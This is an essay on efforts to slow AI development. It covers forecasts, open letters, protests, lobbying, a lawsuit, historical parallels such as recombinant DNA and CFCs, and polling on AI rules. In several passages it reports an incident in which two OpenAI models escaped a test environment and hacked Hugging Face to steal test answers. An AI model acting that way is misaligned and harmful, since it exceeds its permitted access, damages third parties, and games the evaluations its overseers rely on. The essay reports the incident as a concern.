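| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. Even the public's lower forecast, continued at the same pace, would put AI at eight hours by about the end of 2027, but the median member of the public said 2037. People evidently expected progress to slow down, or didn't connect the two questions.

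The superforecasters used to expect slower progress than the experts, for instance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal there by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By the following spring, the superforecasters' predicted date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. The two forecasts cover different skills, but together they suggest that people with good forecasting records can change their timelines substantially after their predictions fail.

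### Does evidence persuade better than argument?

Informed people may change their minds in response to evidence but not argument. Eight weeks of argument barely changed the views of the sceptics and concerned forecasters, and Field's short texts had no clear effect on AI experts, whereas one METR report led several forecasters to move their dates by a year or more.

The comparison is biased against arguments, however, because informed people have already heard most of them, while a new measurement is new to everyone. The Harvard talk, for example, changed the views of newcomers but not of self-described experts, who might also have changed their minds if the arguments had been new to them.

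Most of the people who changed their dates in November also hadn't worked at Anthropic or looked through its internal data. They had read a document by people they trusted and reasoned about what it meant, which is similar to being persuaded by an argument.

The report changed the views of people who were ready for it. The AI Futures Project already had a model in which faster AI research leads quickly to superintelligence, so a larger speed-up almost automatically changed its predicted dates. Somebody who thinks that progress will soon run into other obstacles, or that more capable AI will still be an obedient tool, could accept every number in the report and still not worry. To persuade that person that AI is dangerous, somebody also has to make the argument connecting speed to danger, preferably before the evidence about speed arrives.

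Writing down predictions beforehand makes it harder to ignore a surprise. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions about AI's abilities that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the one about software tasks already seemed too cautious. After a run of AI results in mathematics, the author decided that the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too. That case turned out to be more ambiguous on closer inspection, so even someone who had made specific predictions and was willing to be wrong had trouble deciding whether one had failed.

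## What advocates of slowing AI have tried, and what followed

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build human-level AI, and tried to convince its staff to "maybe stop", or at least to think hard about safety. Ben Goertzel, who led the company, tells the story in an essay quoted in Feedbagel's *A Response to Yudkowsky and Soares's AGI Safety Book*. Webmind closed the following year because it ran out of money, and Goertzel went on trying to build human-level AI elsewhere.

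Someone who knew only the dates might wrongly think Yudkowsky's visit had worked. The same mistake is easy to make about later campaigns, because companies and governments have had many other reasons to worry about AI. A campaign is more likely to have caused something if people did what the campaigners specifically asked and nothing else at the time explains it as well.

### Open letters

Advocates have repeatedly published short statements with as many impressive names underneath as they could get.

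| Date | Who was behind it | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | The world should treat extinction from AI as a priority |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
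| March 2026 | More than 40 organisations | Humans should stay in charge of AI |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI development |

The first letter, from the Future of Life Institute, made the most demanding short-term request. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as quoted in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), and on governments to step in if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company a few months later.

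In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was close to what the institute had asked for in its letter, but Altman criticised the letter on the same occasion, so it was probably not why OpenAI was waiting.

*Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed the letter, describes the public reaction to it as "explosive" and credits the expert signatures with making it credible. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. But the study questions whether the signatories agreed with the letter as fully as readers assumed. People sign for different reasons, so a long list of names can hide disagreement about the danger and the remedy.

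The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the pause letter, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. The statement was a single sentence that didn't require them to do anything. Open letters often involve this trade-off, because powerful people sign more readily when the request is weaker.

Politicians noticed the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. But the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out, so his government was already paying attention.

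Researchers who study the present harms of AI were angry about both 2023 letters. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all the critics complained that the letters neglected problems AI was already causing, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". The campaigners therefore lost some potential allies, at least for a time.

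The later statements had a broader range of supporters. The signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. None of the leading companies stopped work in response. The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, a teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Such a mixed group might help to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Three of these organisations, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued the AI companies together eight months later. Working on a joint statement is one way for organisations to learn whom they can work with, though these three might have found each other anyway.

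Opponents of slowing AI can organise letters just as easily. Willison (2026) describes one from the summer of 2026 that defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it.

### A bestseller and 300 million subscribers

Yudkowsky spent most of two decades trying to make AI safe and persuade the industry to take the danger seriously. In April 2022, TIME (2023) reports, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity", and put the chance of human survival at 0%. A year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that friends had given him "a tiny flash of hope" by telling him that when people outside the industry first hear about the danger, they tend to say maybe nobody should build the technology. He thought this reaction was saner than any he had heard from the industry in 20 years.

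Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to reach those people. They argued for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The book came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. The Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement about five weeks later, but it had already been campaigning for a pause for more than two years and had reason to issue the statement without the book. Goertzel, the developer Yudkowsky had visited in 2000, read the book and was still not persuaded.

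The Team Human campaign, from autumn 2026, can reach far more people than a book. *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists online video creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, including the engineer Mark Rober, with 83.1 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with 25.6 million. They ask for a global slowdown through international agreements. The plan includes tracking the specialised chips used to build AI and creating a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons.

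The audience is smaller than the headline figure, because many people subscribe to several of these channels and many subscribers won't watch a video about AI. The campaign does at least let viewers act by signing with their postal code. The Center for AI Safety was due to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

The creators don't all have the same danger in mind. One signed because AI models had escaped from a test and hacked a real company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. This helps a petition, because people with different concerns can support the same demand. It could become a problem once lawmakers offer concessions, because a law on the water and electricity that data centres use might satisfy the creator concerned about the environment but do nothing about superintelligence.

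### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises legal demonstrations for an international pause. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on human-level AI, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Its organisers see the blockades partly as a way to show worried people that they can act too.

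PauseAI had some success with a narrow complaint. In June 2025 its members protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first publishing the safety information they believed it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI had organised. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

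In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing frontier models. It lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind in London, asking the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. The strikes got news coverage, but neither company agreed to the demands.

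Less than a year later, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan named Hassabis among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. That position is fairly close to what Trazzi had requested. But Altman had moved in the same direction by then, even though the hunger strikers had not targeted OpenAI. Both leaders were more likely responding to the speed of AI progress and to each other than to the strike.

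### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit that started in Britain, meets legislators individually to explain the risk of extinction and ask them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In spring 2025 ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, few of whom had ever had such a briefing, and that about one in three had publicly backed the campaign. By December 2025 it had more than 100 supporters in Parliament.

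The effect of briefing legislators is easier to trace than that of the other tactics. If a legislator attends a briefing and then endorses a statement written by the people who gave it, the briefing probably led to the endorsement. But legislators who accept such meetings may be unusually open to the message.

Signatures alone also don't change the law. Even if all 650 members of the House of Commons agreed to a meeting and a third signed, ControlAI would have about 217 supporters, more than 100 short of a majority. British governments control most of Parliament's time, so persuading a few ministers could matter more than getting another hundred signatures. The campaign may still make it easier for those ministers to act, since they would know many colleagues had already taken a public position.

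### Pressure from inside the companies

Katja Grace's 2022 list of ways to slow AI included organising researchers who think their work might kill everyone, so that they could jointly refuse to do it. Grace thought many people already accepted the argument but hadn't acted on it, and that it wouldn't be hard to help them do so.

The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" organised but did not refuse to do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

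Signatures grew to 1,324 within days, according to Willison. That was still a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) included a tally made on the day of publication, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, which showed large differences between companies.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
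| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or been on holiday. Amodei himself signed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, as Axios reported. Employees put little pressure on their bosses by signing a statement that those bosses support.

The letter could still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. Before the letter, a worried engineer at OpenAI might have kept quiet, assuming that colleagues would find the worry odd, and several hundred others might have done the same. Afterwards they all knew that others shared their worry, including people at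 rival firms.

In early August, the US government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. The letter probably didn't cause the review, which came too soon afterward and differed from what the signatories had asked for. An incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, before the letter, better explains both the letter and the review. Two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

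Six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years in total at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Researchers had resigned with warnings about AI before, but when one left Anthropic, two people who still worked there publicly agreed with the warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on giving AI the intended aims), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.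 Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

A researcher who resigns gives up far more than one who signs a letter, which makes the warning more believable. Sceptics' suspicion that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful doesn't explain why somebody would give up a job at one. But the company also loses a worried researcher who might have argued for caution from the inside.

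The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That weekend Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed.

Coxon's resignation probably didn't change the AI leaders' minds. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in June, and that Altman had spoken about it in July. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) attributes the shift in opinion to the Hugging Face hack, a report that people had tried to use Anthropic's model for bioweapons research, and the build-up of warnings over time. Coxon's resignation was one of those warnings,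 and it may well have affected when the leaders spoke and how many people listened.

It did not stop the work either. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August and told reporters about it on the day Coxon's posts were spreading.

### A lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). They demanded much more than the AI employees did. Their lawsuit also skips most of the steps in public persuasion, because one judge can order a company to stop whatever its executives or the voters believe.

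The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and self-improving AI. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

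Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. This is probably why the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that diverting resources in this way can count as such a loss. The plaintiffs still have to convince a judge that building a new AI model is unlawful, although no statute forbids it, and that an order to stop the whole industry is a reasonable remedy. By mid-November no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

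The title of the plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. Judges are used to evidence about past harms, and AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks.

The plaintiffs also quote the executives' warnings. Amodei has said there is a one in four chance that things will go "really, really badly" with AI, and Musk has talked of "civilization destruction". Years of campaigning to get company leaders to acknowledge the danger may therefore have produced evidence for a court. But if the lawsuit succeeds, lawyers will advise other executives to stop talking about the danger, and the public will lose one of its better sources of warnings.

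### Name the person and the decision

Advocates disagree about whom to persuade. Around the start of 2023, the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Thomas Larsen discussed whether it is worth raising concern among ordinary employees of AI companies.

Wentworth compared the problem to selling software to hospitals. A start-up could advertise in medical magazines, but it would do better to find out who chooses each hospital's software and contact that person. Similarly, someone who wants a law should find out who would draft it, whose votes are in doubt and which officials would enforce it. Someone who wants a company to stop publishing its advances should find the few people who make that decision, who may not have the most senior titles. Wentworth thought that identifying the right people and decisions, and reaching those people, was about 80% of the value. He also wanted advocates to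 explain their reasoning fully, because vague agreement that AI is dangerous won't lead anybody to a particular decision.

Larsen agreed that this was more efficient when campaigners know which decision they want. But he expected the most important decisions to come up inside companies, in situations nobody had foreseen, where outsiders couldn't advise. In his example, an ordinary OpenAI employee testing a system during training notices that it is quickly becoming far more capable than any human. The employee stops the training and shows the results to the company's leaders, who warn DeepMind, and both companies stop building bigger systems. This only works if the employee already understands the danger and the leaders take the employee seriously.

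Wentworth doubted that a large organisation would act on its employees' understanding of AI risk. If a company rewards teams for getting products through safety tests, people will design products to pass the tests, even if each of them is somewhat worried about AI. He thought that organisations of more than about 100 people almost never behave sensibly as a whole, however capable their staff are. Larsen believed that OpenAI had only about 100 employees, and Wentworth conceded that talking to all of them would be practical.

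That argument for talking to everybody has since become much weaker. By July 2026 LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 people at OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident was a partial test of Larsen's example. OpenAI did shut down the unreleased model involved and restrict access to it. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and had contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

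Other events support Larsen's view. Coxon was not a decision-maker, and neither were most of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", but they drew attention to the danger in a way that a private meeting with an executive could not have. Also, a junior researcher persuaded in 2020 might be running a team by 2026, and nobody could have put that person on a list of decision-makers in advance.

Wentworth's rule is easiest to follow when the request is specific. ControlAI and the lawsuit's plaintiffs know whom they need to convince and of what. Team Human has an audience of millions, but only several governments acting together could meet its demand, so it still needs someone to use its signatures to get specific decisions from specific officials.

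### Whether campaigning backfires

For years, many people who feared AI avoided campaigning against it because they thought it would make things worse. Steven Byrnes expected AI researchers to start seeing safety advocates as enemies, and Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs. Some people in the field called such campaigning a betrayal of their friends in AI research.

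Grace rejected the idea that urging caution betrays AI researchers. Grace argued that they presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think it could happen, so urging caution helps them. They also have no right to endanger everyone else. Grace accepted that companies might react badly, but thought people should then say "we might get punished", which is a practical worry rather than a moral one. Even if AI safety researchers needed to stay on good terms with the companies, billions of other people have a stake and could campaign.

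*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, called for more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI", but also recommended banning Microsoft from training large AI models. Campaigners can evidently take different approaches to different companies.

After three years of letters and protests, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some of the most senior, publicly asked for help with slowing down, so the worst version of the prediction has not come true. Nobody knows whether more would have signed without the protests, or whether the protests helped by making the subject harder to avoid.

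Campaigners' factual mistakes can also put researchers off by giving them a reason to ignore the rest of the message. One commenter on the exchange between Wentworth and Larsen feared that clumsy outreach would confirm employees' suspicion that people who worry about AI don't know what they are talking about. Stop AI once claimed that experts see a 14–30% chance of extinction. One of its organisers admitted that this range wrongly combined two figures, one of them from a small survey of self-selected respondents.

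Research on other movements is mixed on how confrontational tactics affect public opinion. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Extreme actions, such as blocking roads or damaging property, made readers identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. The dilemma is that the same actions are good at attracting attention.

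But a movement usually contains several groups, and the extreme ones can make the others look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines described it in the 1980s after finding that donations to moderate US civil rights organisations grew as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but not when that group only made radical demands.

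Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a major motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. Overall support for the latter rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protests, so other news might explain part of the rise.

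If AI campaigns work the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular. The effect depends on people telling the groups apart, which is harder when the movement is young and the names are similar. The studies also measured the general public's opinions, whereas Byrnes was worried about AI researchers. Nobody seems to have studied whether Just Stop Oil made oil company engineers more or less willing to listen to Friends of the Earth.

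The evidence on violence is clearer. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American civil rights protests in the 1960s found that white voters near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved away. The study found that this shift away was probably large enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a threat that it linked to someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it remained committed to non-violence. An attack on an AI company would endanger the researchers whom other campaigners are trying to persuade.

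## How public worry becomes binding rules, and when it does not

In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported a proposal to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Three months earlier, only 1% of voters in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) picked AI as the biggest issue facing the country, while 29% picked the cost of living.

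Both figures can be right. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a ban, but choosing a candidate on that basis may mean giving up something else they want. A legislator therefore has to guess how many people will vote differently because of AI.

Suppose 200,000 people vote in a legislator's district and AI is the top issue for 1% of them. If three-quarters of those 2,000 people want strict rules, supporting the rules wins at most 1,500 votes and loses 500. If advertisements on another subject turned 1% of all voters against the legislator, he or she would lose 2,000 votes, twice the net gain from supporting the rules.

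Somebody also has to write a bill, find legislators to sponsor it and persuade their leaders to schedule time for it. In the US Congress, most bills then need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, its supporters need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages.

### How far policy follows opinion

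In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how much influence ordinary Americans have on policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared these outcomes with the views of people with average incomes, the views of people near the top of the income scale, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

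Policies that average citizens supported were more likely to be adopted. But once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent citizens and interest groups, average citizens' views made almost no difference. The estimated influence was 0.03 for average citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.76 for affluent citizens, where 0 means no influence.

Critics doubt that the method can separate the influence of groups that mostly agree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same questions and found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the original method could miss real influence by average citizens.

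The critics have a good case against the claim that ordinary people have no influence. But Gilens and Page also found that changes favored by about 80% of the public happened only about 43% of the time, and that finding doesn't depend on separating the influence of different groups. On that record, a bill with 68% support would probably fail, even if it were no more ambitious than the average proposal.

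### Recombinant DNA

Slowing down a valuable technology is not unusual. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. That example also shows how much harm caution can do. The more useful question about past cases is when argument was enough to bring about restraint, and when it took an accident or a cheap substitute.

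The strongest evidence that argument can restrain risky research comes from recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments.

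Scientists generally complied, although nobody had been hurt and no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

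The scientists at the meeting were persuaded mainly by argument, but also by fear of what outsiders might do. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable if somebody was harmed, and many participants wanted to act before legislators did.

The pause also required little sacrifice because it lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and came before there was much of a biotechnology industry. Most of the laboratories depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Frontier AI companies would give up far more by pausing, and they don't depend on research grants.

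### Nuclear power

US orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although accidents get much of the credit for stopping nuclear power in the country. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. By then demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates had risen and construction was running far over budget.

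Campaigners contributed to some of those costs. They challenged plants in licensing hearings and in court, and a 1971 court ruling forced the regulator to examine environmental effects more thoroughly. A company that has borrowed billions for a reactor pays interest during every month of delay. Economists still disagree about how much of the cost increase came from regulation and how much from poor management, but opponents could help make reactors a bad investment without convincing the utilities that reactors were dangerous.

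Austria is a better example of persuasion working directly. In a referendum in November 1978, before either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, 50.5% voted against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. But some people may have been voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted at resigning if voters rejected the plant.

Public argument and an accident together led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Campaigners had spent decades building an anti-nuclear movement and a Green party, and a 2002 law set out a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed course within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. The last German reactors closed in 2023. Other countries kept their reactors after Fukushima, so the accident alone can't explain Germany's decision.

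Nuclear plants are easy targets because they are enormous, take years to build and need a licence for each site. Countries that gave them up could burn coal or gas instead, and didn't have to worry that a neighbour with reactors would gain power over them. AI companies can train a new model without building anything new, but they need data centres, which share several of these features with nuclear plants.

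### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. No one had yet observed any damage, and manufacturers called the theory speculative. But many American consumers stopped buying the sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978.

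The spray-can rule is encouraging for people who warn about superintelligence, because a prediction about an invisible danger led to a binding rule. But spray cans were easy to regulate, since manufacturers could switch to other gases or hand pumps and nobody lost much. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder, and in the early 1980s progress on regulating them nearly stopped.

In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. The treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

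Substitutes mattered as much as the ozone hole in the regulation of CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2% of its revenue. In 1986 it said that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company in that position can support a ban and sell the replacement. No obvious substitute would give an AI company everything it hopes to gain from superintelligence, although a narrower system, such as one designed for medical research, could provide some of it.

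### Gene editing and restraint without a world treaty

Countries can also restrict a technology individually, without a shared treaty. No worldwide treaty bans heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it was not binding. But Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

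The prohibition has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue the technology even though it might make them more competitive.

That advantage would take decades to appear, however, because edited children have to grow up. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can also have their embryos screened instead of edited. A government that expects a rival to gain a military advantage from AI within two years faces much more pressure to go ahead. American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025, so even the restraint on embryo editing may not last.

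| Technology | Cost of holding back | What people could see | Who had to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Months of delay for some experiments | No known accident | Mainly publicly funded laboratories |
| Nuclear power | Abandoned plants and more use of other fuels | Accidents and the plants themselves | Utilities and national governments |
| CFCs | Moderate once substitutes existed | A measured loss of ozone | A limited number of chemical companies |
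| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | One widely condemned case | Fertility clinics and researchers in many countries |
| Frontier AI | Very large, at least for the companies | Cyberattacks and failed tests, but no catastrophe | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |

AI's one advantage in this comparison is that few companies work at the frontier. Watching every company that can afford the largest training runs would be easier than watching every fertility clinic. But less capable systems become cheaper to build over time, so that advantage could shrink.

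The cases also suggest why campaigners should prepare proposals before they have the votes. The political scientist John Kingdon described "policy windows", brief periods when a problem has politicians' attention, a solution is ready and the political mood allows action. Germany had worked out how to close its reactors before Fukushima, and diplomats had been negotiating about ozone before the hole appeared.

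### Same voters, different questions

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much wording affects opinion on AI rules. In its June survey, 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% to 21% |
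| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with no AI-specific rules | Ban, 57% to 21% |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with AI rules | Data centres with rules, 47% to 38% |

In one survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the only alternative was no government action and 21% when there were other options. People who want the government to do something will choose a ban over nothing. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote the survey accurately and leave readers with opposite impressions.

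The survey also asked whether companies should avoid building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and 82% agreed. This is similar to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over standards, which would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. But the 82% were not offered an alternative, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Some may also have wanted to allow systems more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans.

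Voters may have preferred standards partly because the question made them sound effective. The standards would require guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to build such guardrails would see less difference between the standards and a ban. The survey doesn't show what people would choose if they became convinced of that.

The AI Policy Institute isn't neutral either. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. The institute used online panels that people choose to join. But it published the full wording and, in most of the policy questions, attached the strongest objection to each option, which is more than many pollsters do.

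Data for Progress asked voters about a single proposal and offered no milder option. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The poll appeared two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so these voters were judging an outline rather than a detailed text. Both Data for Progress and the bill's sponsors are progressive, but the firm's politics can't easily explain why so many Republicans agreed.

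Mentioning China can reduce support for limits on AI. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The prospect of China taking the lead weakened that support but did not produce a majority for going fast. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more recent state polling in which voters backed safety measures over winning the AI race.

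Offering a "not sure" option can change a poll's headline figure. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 57% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, while 15% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure raises the 57% to 67%, close to the 64% in the Associated Press poll in October. Someone who compared only the 57% and the 64% might think worry had grown a lot over the summer. In the Blue Rose survey, 44% were also optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic, so apparently many people want slower progress on a technology they are optimistic about.

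### Where AI ranks

A majority can fear AI and still vote on other issues. In September 2026, Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), while 1% of Americans called AI the country's biggest issue. These results are compatible, because a person may think that AI could end humanity but probably won't, or that paying for groceries is more urgent.

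Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 adults for the Pew Research Center in July. Almost half (49%) were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly fewer than the 56% who were very concerned about petrol prices. But when registered voters were asked to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% named something economic, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list. The open question is the harder test because people have to think of AI themselves.

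*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey by Punchbowl News, found that 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% listed inflation. Staff who expect AI to matter so little to voters have little reason to advise a senator to take political risks over superintelligence.

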